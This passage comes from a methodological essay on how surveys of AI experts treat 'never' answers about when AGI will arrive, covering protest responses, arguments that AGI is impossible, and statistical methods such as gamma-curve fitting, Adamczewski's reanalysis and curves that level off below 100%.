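| Considered belief | Compare it with the person's other answers, such as her probability for 2100 and her view of research methods | They all imply that AGI won't arrive |
| Small chance rounded to nothing | Ask for the rough size of the chance, from 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a million | She picks anything above the lowest range |
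| "I don't know" | Offer a "don't know" option to a random half of the sample | "Never" is less common in that half |
| Objection to the question | Ask for a reason, and vary the definition or the named sponsor at random | She criticises the wording, or "never" becomes more common with one sponsor than another |

The random comparisons need more people than many expert surveys have had. If Müller and Bostrom had split their 170 responses into halves and a "don't know" option had cut the share answering "never" at the 90% level from 16.5% to 10%, the difference would have been five or six people, which could easily be chance. With 400 people in each half, the same percentage-point drop would be fairly convincing. A random comparison also can't identify which individuals would have switched.

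Asking people for their reasons can identify what each person meant by "never", and it works in small samples. But people can give several reasons, as Bishop did, or invent one because the form demands it. A follow-up such as "Would you still say 'never' if 'profession' meant any job that employs at least 10,000 people?" would draw more information from someone with Bishop's objection than an open comment box would, although it would slightly change the event being asked about.

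### Whether to discard protest answers

The case for removing protests is that someone who clicks "never" because she dislikes the word "superintelligence" hasn't made a forecast, and she may not be certain that AGI won't arrive. Protests can be a large share of the "never" answers because there are few of them in total. If 14 of the 28 "never" clicks at 90% in Müller and Bostrom's survey were protests, dropping those respondents would cut the share answering "never" from 16.5% to 9%.

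But the people most likely to object to the question are also the most likely to think AGI is impossible. An analyst who believes in AGI may find their actual reasons for saying "never" confused and misclassify them as protests. Excluding Bishop's answer because he attacked the definition would also exclude his view that no machine could have the understanding required.

Screening only the "never" answers would also be unfair. Toth and Pfeifer might have entered years that were pure guesses, and nobody proposes checking people who wrote "2045" for protests or guesses. Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked their follow-up question regardless of the number a person had given, and an AGI survey should do the same. If an analyst removes people who answered "never" but say they don't know, people who named a date but say they don't know should be removed too. The share of "never" answers could then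 rise or fall.

Some sceptics are missing before any analyst removes answers, because they decline to take part. According to 80,000 Hours, three superforecasters declined to join the extinction tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy the forecasting. Dreyfus was similarly dismissive when he refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. About 379 of the people invited to that survey never answered. If a tenth of them, to pick an illustrative figure, stayed away because they were sure HLMI was impossible, replies from those 38 would have raised the share answering "never" at 10% from 1.2% to about 19%. Nobody knows the real proportion, but with so many invitees silent, a survey that deletes the objections it did receive loses some of its only evidence about sceptics.

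## Impossible in principle, or possible but never built

A person who has thought carefully and still answers "never" may believe any of four things about AGI:

- Machines can't have the ability at all.
- A suitable machine is possible, but people will never find out how to make one.
- People could make one but won't, because of a catastrophe, a ban, the cost or a lack of interest.
- People will make one but will never agree that it counts.

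The claims overlap a little, since a catastrophe could also stop people from finding out how to build AGI. But they have different consequences. A 30% probability that AGI will never be developed could reflect a limit in nature, which no government can change, or an expected ban, which would depend partly on governments.

Pollsters have rarely asked people who answer "never" whether they think AGI is impossible in principle or possible but won't be built. One vote at the 2006 Dartmouth conference came close. On the question about understanding the brain's basic operations, 21% chose the last option, which Müller and Bostrom give as "never (we will never understand enough)". That wording fits the claim that people won't find out how to build AGI. In the other two questions they printed, the option was just "never".

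### The same 30% for opposite reasons

The main division is between whether AGI is possible and whether anyone builds it if it is:

P(ever) = P(possible) × P(built, given possible).

"Possible" here means that the laws of nature allow a machine that meets the definition. The other factor covers everything else that has to go right for such a machine to be built. The probability that AGI is never developed is 1 − P(ever).

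Suppose Priya thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI is possible, and is sure that people would eventually build it if they could. Tom is sure that AGI is possible but thinks there is a 70% chance that anyone will ever build it. Both therefore put the probability that AGI will never be developed at 30%. If someone then proved to them that AGI is possible, Priya's estimate would drop to zero and Tom's would stay at 30%.

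A condition in the question can also separate them. Say Tom's 30% is made up of 25 points for a catastrophe that ends research first and 5 points for a permanent ban. If he has to assume no such catastrophe, he should drop the 25 points and rescale the rest, which gives 5/75, or about 7%. Priya wasn't worried about catastrophe, so she still says 30%. On Müller and Bostrom's form, which included an assumption of this kind, she would click "never" at 90% and he would name a year.

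A pollster could split the question further and ask for the chance that AGI is possible, that people find out how to build it, that they build it, and that others agree it counts as AGI. But this can exaggerate doubt. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 90% chance implies a 34% chance that AGI will never be developed, because four 0.9s multiplied together make about 0.66. She might have said 10% if asked directly. Each probability also has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Otherwise, if she doubts that people will find out how to build AGI because she suspects it is impossible, she counts the same doubt twice.

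### What a question's conditions leave out

In their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 form had a narrower condition, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Both exclude a nuclear war that ends research, but neither clearly excludes a ban on AI. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had to decide whether a ban on one field would be a major disruption to science as a whole, and whether it would be a negative one, which someone who wanted a ban might well deny.

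These conditions matter more for "never" than for near dates. Caviola and Saad (2025) point out in *Futures with Digital Minds* that the risk of a catastrophe coming first adds up over time, so it should lower their survey respondents' probabilities most for later years.

ESPAI's no-disruption clause applies to HLMI but not to FAOL. For both milestones, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a respondent who expects employers to keep human workers forever, out of loyalty or because the law requires it, should still give a date.

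However, the feasibility instruction asks respondents to set aside only the final choice of whether to use the machines. If governments permanently banned AI research in 2030, labs might never become able to build HLMI, in which case "never" would be a correct forecast. Cost also still matters to some extent, because a machine that could do everything but always cost more to run than people's wages would not meet ESPAI's definition of HLMI.

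LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be commercially available, so whether AGI is ever developed again depends on people's choices as well as on cost. A system that a government kept secret or a company used only internally wouldn't meet the definition.

The table shows what could make "never" the right answer to each question. "Never" would be right for all five if AGI is impossible or if no one ever finds out how to build it.

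| Question | Catastrophe | Ban, or choice not to build | High running costs | Disagreement over what counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2011 conference survey | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| HLMI, 2012–13 survey | No | Probably | Perhaps | No |
| HLMI, ESPAI | No | Only if it stops the research | Yes | No |
| FAOL, ESPAI | Yes | Only if it stops the research | Yes | No |
| AGI, LEAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

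Only LEAP's question depends on other people agreeing that AGI exists, and this requirement is a real obstacle. In September 2026, for example, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither specified a definition or a test.

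A test might not have settled the matter. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. People who disagree about which set-up is fair can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

In autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts whether there was likely to be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of those who answered, 49% thought it unlikely and 45% thought it likely. The centre didn't ask them to explain, so the 49% could include people who expected AGI by 2040 but thought scientists would still disagree about whether it had been achieved.

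### Arguments that machines can't do it

Few survey respondents who answer "never" explain why, but several writers have argued for that answer at length. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the most sweeping case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), where they conclude that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that human intelligence comes from the brain and nervous system, which form a complex system that keeps changing in ways past observations don't capture. To put that intelligence into a computer, engineers would need an adequate mathematical model of it, whether written by hand or learned from data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can model complex systems that well, so no computer will ever match human intelligence.

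The weak point is the premise that building an AGI requires a model of the human system. An AGI has to do people's work, and it can do that without predicting what a brain will do next. A chess program, for example, can beat a grandmaster without a model of the grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines can't master conversation and social life because these, too, are too complex to model. That claim is harder to accept now that chatbots have become much more fluent than they were when the book came out. Anyone who accepts the whole argument should click "never" in all three boxes on Müller and Bostrom's form, since nearly every profession involves talking to people.

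Iris van Rooij and colleagues are similarly pessimistic in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), but they accept that human thinking may be a form of computation. They argue that nobody could find the right program. In their thought experiment, an engineer can collect as much data on human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method to find a program that behaves in a human-like way noticeably more often than chance. They prove that any method that could reliably do this in a feasible amount of time could also solve problems that computer scientists firmly believe have no fast solution. They conclude that human-level AI is intractable, meaning the time needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no real project could finish.

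Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied the same year that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the data. A task that is intractable across all conceivable patterns of behaviour can still be manageable for the pattern humans follow, especially with a learning method that suits that pattern. The proof lacks the precise account it would need of what makes behaviour human-like.

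Someone who accepts the proof can set P(possible) at 100% and P(built, given possible) at nearly zero. On Müller and Bostrom's form, she would click the same three boxes as a follower of Landgrebe and Smith, so their responses wouldn't show which view each held.

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus instead criticized the AI programs of his time, which applied explicit rules to explicit facts. He argued that people cope with everyday life through a sense of what is relevant, which they get from having bodies and needs and growing up among other people. In his view, programs of that kind will always fall short because nobody can write this sense down as a complete list of facts and rules.

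One reply is that neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. Dreyfus took them more seriously in later editions, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human-like bodies and needs. He also accepted that somebody could in principle build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were enough like a human's. His argument therefore supports "never" for programs on ordinary computers, but not necessarily for machines in general.

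Some researchers share his emphasis on the body but draw an optimistic conclusion. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research, includes a chapter on "embodied AI", an approach that treats a body's interaction with the real world as essential to intelligence. The chapter says nobody can yet build an embodied agent that performs at human level across a broad range of tasks, but it finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far.

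The physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known mathematical argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their understanding doesn't come from following any such set of rules. He concluded that no computer can have this understanding, because computers only follow rules.

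The usual reply is that mathematicians can see only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove that much too. To see that the statement is true, they would have to know that the rules describing their own reasoning are consistent, and nobody has shown that they can.

Penrose's conclusion applies only to computers. He thought that the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate, which leaves open whether another kind of machine could use the same physics. Someone who agrees with him could answer "never" to Michie's 1972 question, which was about a "computing system", and still give a date for ESPAI's "unaided machines". They could also give a date for Müller and Bostrom's milestone, even if they counted only ordinary computers, because most professions don't require mathematical insight.

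An argument can affect a respondent's answer without convincing her. If she gives Landgrebe and Smith a 15% chance of being right, her probability that AGI will never be developed must be at least 15%. When asked for the year by which AGI is 90% likely, she should then click "never", even though she thinks they are probably wrong.

### Asking about possibility and arrival separately

Caviola and Saad asked separately whether "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience, are possible and whether they will ever be created, though their subject was not AGI. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people, mostly researchers on digital minds, specialists in AI research and policy, philosophers and other academics, along with seven professional forecasters. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 73% that one will ever be created, and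 65% that one will be created by 2100.

The averages are more useful for splitting up "never", because subtracting one average from another gives a meaningful result and subtracting medians generally doesn't. The average probabilities were 86.4% for possible, 70.7% for ever created and 62.6% for created by 2100. If largely the same people answered all three questions, their beliefs divide up like this:

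| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Someone creates a digital mind by 2100 | 62.6% |
| Someone creates the first one after 2100 | 8.1% |
| Digital minds are possible, but nobody ever creates one | 15.7% |
| Digital minds are impossible | 13.6% |

The average probability that digital minds will never be created was therefore about 29%. Slightly more than half of that came from doubt that anyone would create one even if it were possible. Dividing 70.7 by 86.4 gives a probability of about 82% that digital minds will be created if they are possible.

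Respondents' doubts about possibility were mostly about whether experience depends on how a system functions or on its being made of living tissue. Their reasons for doubting that such minds will be created included a major technological setback, regulation, a lack of incentive, and a deliberate decision not to take on obligations to them. When respondents explained their dates, the barrier they mentioned most, by far, was a catastrophe happening first. Asking them to assume no disruption would probably have cut the 15.7% substantially and changed the 13.6% little.

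Those two figures are hard to separate because "possible in principle" is ambiguous. Some comments noted that it could mean logically possible or possible under the laws of nature. A respondent who took it to mean logically possible could answer 100% and then give a lower probability of creation because of her doubts about silicon.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important. Their split between "impossible" and "possible but never built" also shouldn't be applied directly to AGI. A machine that felt nothing could still do every job, so doubts about whether silicon can support experience aren't reasons to think AGI is impossible, and the share answering "impossible" should be lower for AGI. A catastrophe or a ban could prevent either digital minds or AGI from being built.

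A larger survey directly measured the probability that people assign to "never" but didn't separate its possible causes. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. On average, the researchers gave a 29% probability that AI will never have subjective experience, almost exactly the same as Caviola and Saad's respondents. But their median was only 10%, compared with 27% in the smaller survey, so the more doubtful half of the researchers must have given "never" at least 47% on average. The AI researchers were therefore much more divided than Caviola and Saad's respondents, despite the similar averages. The public was more doubtful than the researchers, with a median of 25% and an average of 37%.

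Answers to the direct question also reveal a problem with the same survey's questions about dates. Respondents who were asked to name a year for each fixed probability couldn't select "never", so most of the public must have had no correct year to give for 90%. They named years anyway, with a median of 2075. The researchers' median was 2100, although they thought "never" less likely. The public's dates make more sense as answers to "when, if it happens?"

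Some of the public's extra doubt may reflect a belief that people will choose not to build AI with subjective experience. In the same survey, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never build it, compared with 17% of researchers. The totals don't show whether the people who held this view also expected developers to abstain.

In its spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040, though its post on the highlights doesn't include their answers. Such a question can show whether people worry more about technical obstacles or about politics, but a factor that blocks AGI until 2040 may only delay it. Someone could expect an electricity shortage to hold up AGI for a decade, for instance, and still expect AGI to arrive eventually. To find out whether panelists think AGI will never arrive, the institute could ask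 whether they expect each obstacle to last indefinitely.

### Why doubts about scaling are not a "never"

AAAI's 2025 report attracted the most attention for a different result: 76% of survey respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes the question as being about large language models, which is narrower than the original wording. It also presents the 76% as a share of all 475 researchers in the survey. The number who answered this question was probably smaller, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. For example, only 31% chose embodied AI.

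Whatever the base, the respondents were judging one way of reaching AGI. If scaling fails, another method might still work:

P(ever) = P(scaling works) + P(scaling fails) × P(another method works, given that scaling fails).

Suppose two researchers each give scaling a 15% chance of producing AGI, so both would answer "unlikely" or "very unlikely" in AAAI's survey. The first thinks that if scaling fails, there is an 80% chance that something else will eventually succeed. Her probability that AGI is never developed is therefore 85% × 20% = 17%. The second puts the chance of an alternative succeeding at 20%, so his probability is 85% × 80% = 68%.

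Other answers suggest that many respondents had an alternative in mind. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. More than 60% thought human-level reasoning would need a mixture of neural networks and symbolic AI, which uses explicit logical rules. People who name a missing ingredient presumably think it could be added, though they may not be confident that it would be enough. RTInsights also notes that the survey doesn't settle whether AGI is feasible.

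Even a firm sceptic about scaling can expect AGI to arrive eventually. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post, argues that unsolved research problems make the scaling route impossible, such as AI models' inability to learn from video nearly as well as from text. But its author expects researchers to solve this too, since "everything will be solved eventually, barring catastrophe". Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that no such catastrophe would happen, so someone with this view should have named a year for 90% probability, however distant.

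## How analysts turn "never" into a number

To get one forecast from hundreds of answers, an analyst has to rank or average them, but "never" isn't a number. Analysts have dealt with this by leaving "never" out, ranking it after every date, replacing it with a very large number of years, or fitting a curve to each person's answers. The choice can move a published date by decades or remove a respondent's doubt from the result.

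### Leaving "never" out

Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" answers from their averages. Their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 2022, 2040 and 2075. If nobody left a box blank, 168 people named a year for 10%, 163 for 50% and 142 for 90%, so each median describes a different group. The 90% group contains only people who were at least 90% sure that HLMI would eventually arrive, but the paper's abstract gives 2075 as the median estimate of "respondents".

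If the 28 "never" answers at 90% count as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers falls between the 85th and 86th earliest, at about the 60th percentile of the 142 named years. Müller and Bostrom don't give that percentile, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The median named year is 63 years after 2012, and the mean is 171 years after. A log-normal curve (a common shape for data with a long tail of high values) with that median and mean has a standard deviation of about 430 years, close to the published 396. Its 60th percentile is around 2100, so leaving out "never" probably made the median 90% date about 25 years earlier.

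The other two medians hardly change. Counting the 7 clicks at 50% would move the median only to the 52nd or 53rd percentile of the named years, and counting the 2 clicks at 10% would move that median even less.

Leaving people out also differs from asking everyone "when, if it happens?". Someone who gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever arriving can answer that question, and her 90% date is the year by which her overall probability reaches 72%. Müller and Bostrom's method instead drops her from the 90% figure, so 2075 is not a conditional forecast from the whole group.

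### Ranking "never" after every date

Finding a median only requires putting the answers in order, so an analyst can rank "never" after every date without giving it a value. If more than half of the respondents choose "never", the median is "never".

Walsh, whose list ended with 2100, "after 2100" and "never", interpolated his medians between the two nearest dates. If *a* and *b* are those dates and *C* is the share of respondents who chose a given date or an earlier one, the median is

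*a* + (*b* − *a*) × (50% − *C*(*a*)) / (*C*(*b*) − *C*(*a*)).

Imagine 100 respondents, of whom 30 choose 2075 or earlier, 15 choose 2100, 40 choose "after 2100" and 15 choose "never". Only 45 chose 2100 or earlier, so the median answer is "after 2100". If the analyst drops the 15 who said "never", the median of the remaining 85 falls between 2075 and 2100, and the formula gives 2096.

Any result later than 2100 depends on the year the analyst assigns to "after 2100". If Walsh got the AI experts' 90% median of 2109 by treating that option as 2125, treating it as 2200 would have given 2136.

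The two treatments also complicate Walsh's comparison, which found Müller and Bostrom's respondents closest to his non-experts. For a 90% chance, Müller and Bostrom's median was 2075, compared with 2060 for Walsh's non-experts and 2109 for his AI experts. But 2075 leaves out "never", while Walsh's medians presumably count it. On the estimate above, ranking "never" last would move 2075 to around 2100, much closer to the AI experts. Walsh's conclusion still holds for the 10% and 50% dates, which the treatment of "never" barely affects.

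### Replacing "never" with a hundred million years

Analysts need a number to calculate a mean or fit a curve. In their 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced "never", "infinity" and similar answers with the largest number of years anyone else gave. In 2023 they used 100,000,000 years.

Under the 2022 rule, the number assigned to "never" depends on the longest forecast among the other respondents. If that forecast is 500 years, someone who thinks full automation of labor (FAOL) is impossible gets the same number as someone who expects it in 500 years. The 2023 number, a hundred million years, avoids that confusion because few people expect anything to take that long.

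Another cleaning rule could make some respondents look less doubtful than they were. When respondents typed a number between 2000 and 3000, Grace and colleagues assumed they meant a calendar year and subtracted the year of the survey. This is nearly always right, but someone who typed "2500" in 2023 to mean a wait of 2,500 years would have been recorded as expecting a wait of 477 years.

The size of the number that replaces "never" can change a mean greatly, but it doesn't affect a median as long as the number is larger than every other answer. If Müller and Bostrom had replaced "never" with 5000, the latest year on their menu, the mean date for a 90% chance would have moved from 2183 to about 2647. With Grace and colleagues' number, the mean would have been more than 16 million years away.

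The raw means are therefore useless as forecasts, but dividing each mean by 100,000,000 gives roughly the share of people who typed "never". The table does this for the six means Adamczewski lists for 2023.

| Milestone and probability | Mean answer (years) | Implied share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 41 | None |
| HLMI, 50% | 1,310 | None |
| HLMI, 90% | 457,000 | 0.5% |
| FAOL, 10% | 508,000 | 0.5% |
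| FAOL, 50% | 784,000 | 0.8% |
| FAOL, 90% | 1,010,000 | 1.0% |

Huge answers other than "never" can also raise a mean, and at least one person seems to have given some. For FAOL at 50%, three "never" answers among about 395 people would give a mean of about 760,000 years, 24,000 below the published figure. Multiplied by 395 people, that gap is nearly ten million years, so somebody may have typed ten million. A single answer of a million years would account for most of the 1,310-year mean for HLMI.

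Someone who puts the date for even odds ten million years away is almost as sceptical as someone who types "never". A count of "never" answers would miss that person, and it would wrongly include anyone who actually typed 100,000,000. Checking the individual answers should resolve these cases. AI Impacts has published an anonymised dataset, and Adamczewski's online repository *espai* (username tadamcz) contains data and code for the reanalysis.

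### A curve that has to reach 100%

The survey's headline dates don't come from these means. The method goes back to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey. Its researchers fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and then averaged all the curves. A gamma curve starts at 0% and climbs to 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one that stretches it along the time axis. The researchers chose the pair that minimised

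(*F*(*t*₁) − *p*₁)² + (*F*(*t*₂) − *p*₂)² + (*F*(*t*₃) − *p*₃)²,

where each *t* is a number of years, each *p* is the probability the respondent attached to it, and *F* is the fitted curve.

Every gamma curve reaches 100%, so the method can't represent a probability that AGI will never be developed. How it treats respondents who doubt it will be depends on where in the form they typed "never".

A person who answers 20 years for a 10% chance of AGI, 50 years for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance puts the probability that AGI is never developed somewhere between 10% and 50%. The cleaning rule replaces her "never" with 100 million years. A gamma curve can pass exactly through her first two answers, but it will have reached 100% long before 100 million years, so it misses the third answer by 10 percentage points. That adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares. A curve that climbed slowly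 enough to be at 90% after 100 million years would miss the first two answers by much more, so her "never" has no effect on the best fit. The fitted curve gives a 90% chance after about 100 years and 99% after about 160, even though she answered that the chance would never reach 90%.

When someone answers "never" to all three questions, analysts record a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, all at 100 million years. The best-fitting curve passes through the average, 50%, at that date. Three answers on one date don't determine the curve's shape, but with an ordinary shape, the chance within the next century is less than one in a million. The curve therefore stays near zero over any period likely to be plotted, although it still treats the person as certain that the milestone will eventually arrive.

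The FAOL means suggest that about one person in 2023 gave a date for a 10% chance of the milestone and answered "never" for the two higher probabilities. If the answers are "40 years", "never" and "never", and each "never" is replaced with 100 million years, the least-squares curve passes through 10% after 40 years and 70% after 100 million. To climb that slowly later, the curve has to rise very steeply at first, and it gives the milestone about a 6% chance within the first year. If "never" were replaced with 1,000 years instead, the first-year chance would be less than 1%.

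Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the number they substituted for "never". This is believable for the combined results, because so few people typed "never", but it isn't true for every individual curve.

The method therefore records only the firmest doubts and leaves out moderate ones, which are far more common. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 people clicked "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing, but 21 of them named a year for a 50% chance. A gamma fit would have treated all 21 as certain that HLMI would eventually be developed.

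In ESPAI, the assumption matters most for the half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years and so could not type "never". On average, they gave HLMI a 55% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 25% chance within 50. The gamma curves put all of the remaining 45% and 75% on later dates.

The date for a 50% chance of HLMI, 2047, doesn't depend much on this, because it falls within the 40 years that the form covered. The FAOL date, 2116, depends on it more, because it is 93 years after the survey and the last fixed year was only 50 years after. For half of the respondents, the probabilities between those years come entirely from the fitted curves.

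Using the original method, Adamczewski finds that the combined FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. If the fixed-years half had meant all of their unassigned probability as "never", the combined curve would level off a little above 60% and never reach 80%. That is an extreme case, since the other half's answers suggest that most of the unassigned probability was for late dates, but the fitting method rules it out regardless of the answers.

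### What Adamczewski changed

Adamczewski's reanalysis, which AI Impacts (2024) published in December, examines each choice in this method. He first objects that a gamma curve can match any two points but usually not three. When it can't match all three, it tends to fit two well and the other poorly, and the poorly fitted point is always the 10% or the 90% point. In one example, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This reduced her remaining doubt from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000, even though she had given a date for every probability rather than answering "never". He thinks more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

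He blames the sum of squares, which treats an error of 5 percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. In terms of odds, the second error is far larger. He prefers **log loss**, which adds up

−[*p* log *F*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *F*(*t*))]

over the three answers. If a respondent says 90% and the curve is very close to 100%, the second term becomes very large, so the fit can't ignore her doubt.

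Log loss works well for ordinary answers but can go badly wrong when "never" has been converted to 100 million years. For the person who answered 20 years, 50 years and "never", it strongly penalises any gamma curve that is practically at 100% after 100 million years. The best gamma curve is then almost flat, with about a 30% chance at both 20 and 50 years and more than 20% within the first year. Log loss thus fits her third answer at the expense of the other two, whereas fitting by the sum of squares ignores the third. Both problems come from the mistake of turning "never" into a date.

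Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curve with flexible curves of his own design, which always pass through all three points. For the same respondent, such a curve would pass through 50% after 50 years and 90% after 100 million years. Her probability wouldn't get close to 100% within two centuries, but it could be 55% or 85% by then, for example, depending on the curve's shape between those two points.

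Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast. He also tried other standard curves, including the Weibull, and none had a dramatic effect. This is reassuring about using a gamma curve, but all of these curves eventually reach 100%. He didn't compare them with curves that can level off below 100%, so his result can't show that assuming an eventual 100% is harmless.

The method of combining the individual curves made a much bigger difference. Earlier analyses took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. He rates the numerical impact as high but has very low confidence that the change is an improvement. He chose the median partly because it gives the same curve whether an analyst combines probabilities for each year or years for each probability. It can also handle "never" as Walsh's ranking does.

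For every milestone he examined, the median probability starts below the mean and later rises above it. Opinion on FAOL is so divided that by 2080 the individual curves form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. By 2500 most are close to 100%, but a sizeable minority of lower curves still pulls the mean down.

Any serious doubt about FAOL would show up in that minority. Suppose 60 people are certain that it will arrive and 40 are certain that it won't. The mean probability of arrival eventually levels off at 60%, but the median reaches 100%. If ten of the believers become doubters, the mean falls by 10 points, while the median could be any value between 0% and 100%. The mean is therefore better for estimating an average probability of never, and the median describes the middle respondent.

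Adamczewski partly makes up for this by shading the range that contains the middle half of individual forecasts. His preferred summary pools the HLMI and FAOL answers and gives an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of forecasts for that year runs from 25% to 100%, so about a quarter of the experts gave at least a 75% chance that automation would come later or never, which the 80% figure alone doesn't show.

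He also discusses the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme probabilities more influence. Suppose two people give a milestone a 99% chance of ever being reached and a third gives it 1%. The ordinary mean is 66%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 82%. If the third person says one in a million instead, the ordinary mean is still about 66%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 18%. If she says zero, the geometric mean of odds also gives zero, whatever the other two think.

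The ESPAI data contain many answers of exactly 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski had to cap the extremes before using this method, for example by raising every answer below 1% to 1%. The result depended heavily on the cap. A cap of about 1 in 10 gave results similar to the ordinary mean, but he considers that cap extreme for a survey that asks about 10% and 90%. Since people who say 0% often mean something slightly higher, a method in which a single 0% can determine the result seems a poor choice for estimating the probability of "never".

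### Curves that can level off

An analyst can avoid turning "never" into a date by giving each person a curve that doesn't have to reach 100%:

*F*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) × *G*(*t*).

Here *p* is the probability a person gives to the milestone never arriving, and *G* is an ordinary curve, such as a gamma distribution, for when it arrives if it does. Medical statisticians use the same method, called a cure model, for patients who may never relapse. The mean of people's curves levels off at 100% minus their average probability of never.

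The table shows how different treatments of "never" affect the combined chance of the milestone for three invented respondents. Hana gives the milestone a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 58. For the same three probabilities, Marcus answers 20 years, 50 years and "never", and Chiara answers "never" each time. Their assumed probabilities that the milestone will never be reached are 0%, 30% and 100%, respectively.

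| Time from now | Leave out anyone who said "never" | Gamma curves, mean | Gamma curves, median | Levelling curves, mean | Levelling curves, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 38% | 16% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| 50 years | 85% | 45% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 100 years | 99% | 63% | 90% | 56% | 69% |
| 200 years | 100% | 67% | 100% | 57% | 70% |
| Ever | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 70% |

For the first 50 years, the gamma and levelling curves give the same results because both pass through the dates Marcus named. After that, the gamma curve raises his probability to 100%, while the levelling curve stops at 70%. Excluding respondents has the largest effect because the whole forecast then comes from Hana.

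The mean of the gamma curves also seems to level off, at 67%, but only because the number that replaced "never" is so large. Chiara's curve will start to climb after some millions of years, and the mean will eventually reach 100%.

A serious weakness of the levelling curves is that the 30% for Marcus was an assumption. His answers fix two points on his curve, at 20 and 50 years, and otherwise show only that it never reaches 90%. For any probability of never between 10% and 50%, there is a gamma curve that, after scaling down, passes exactly through both points. Depending on which probability is used, the mean in the table levels off anywhere from 50% to 63%. Hana's probability of never could also be as high as 10%, and Chiara's could be as low as 90%. Allowing for all three widens the range to between 47% and 67%.

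Three dated answers can't test whether a gamma curve is the right choice, because the model has three unknowns (the shape of *G*, its stretch along the time axis, and *p*). If a gamma curve doesn't quite match someone's answers, the fit can adjust *p* to compensate. An analyst who chose a different curve could therefore get a different probability of never from the same answers.

Answers for fixed years constrain the probability of never even less. Someone who gave exactly the 2023 medians for HLMI (10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40) could put the probability of never anywhere from 0% to 50%. An ordinary gamma curve, which assumes that probability is 0%, comes within 4 percentage points of all three answers and reaches 99% after about 210 years. A gamma curve scaled to level off at 60%, which implies a 40% probability of never, comes within 2 points.

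The second curve fits slightly better, but that doesn't show that this person assigns a 40% probability to "never". If she rounded each answer to the nearest 10%, her actual probabilities could differ from her answers by up to 5 percentage points, which is more than either curve's error.

Asking each respondent "What is the probability that this will never happen?" would help far more than adding respondents, because a thousand people with the same three answers would leave the same range open. An analyst could enter the answer as *p* and use the three dated points only for timing. For surveys that didn't ask this question, an analyst who makes no further assumptions can only set lower and upper limits on the average probability of never. In the 2023 answers for HLMI, those limits are about 0% and 10% for the half who gave years, and 0% and 45% for the half who gave probabilities.

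## Questions that stop at a date such as 2100

Nobody can confirm a forecast that AGI will never be developed, so organisers of forecasting tournaments usually ask whether it will be developed by a date such as 2100. A "no" then covers both "never" and "after that date".

Few of today's forecasters will be alive in 2100 to receive a score, so organisers also need a way to reward accuracy sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on extinction risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), used "reciprocal scoring" for its long-run questions, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* This method rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, which are available within months. A forecaster who is alone in believing that AGI will never be developed therefore earns little reward for that view.

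### LEAP's question about AGI

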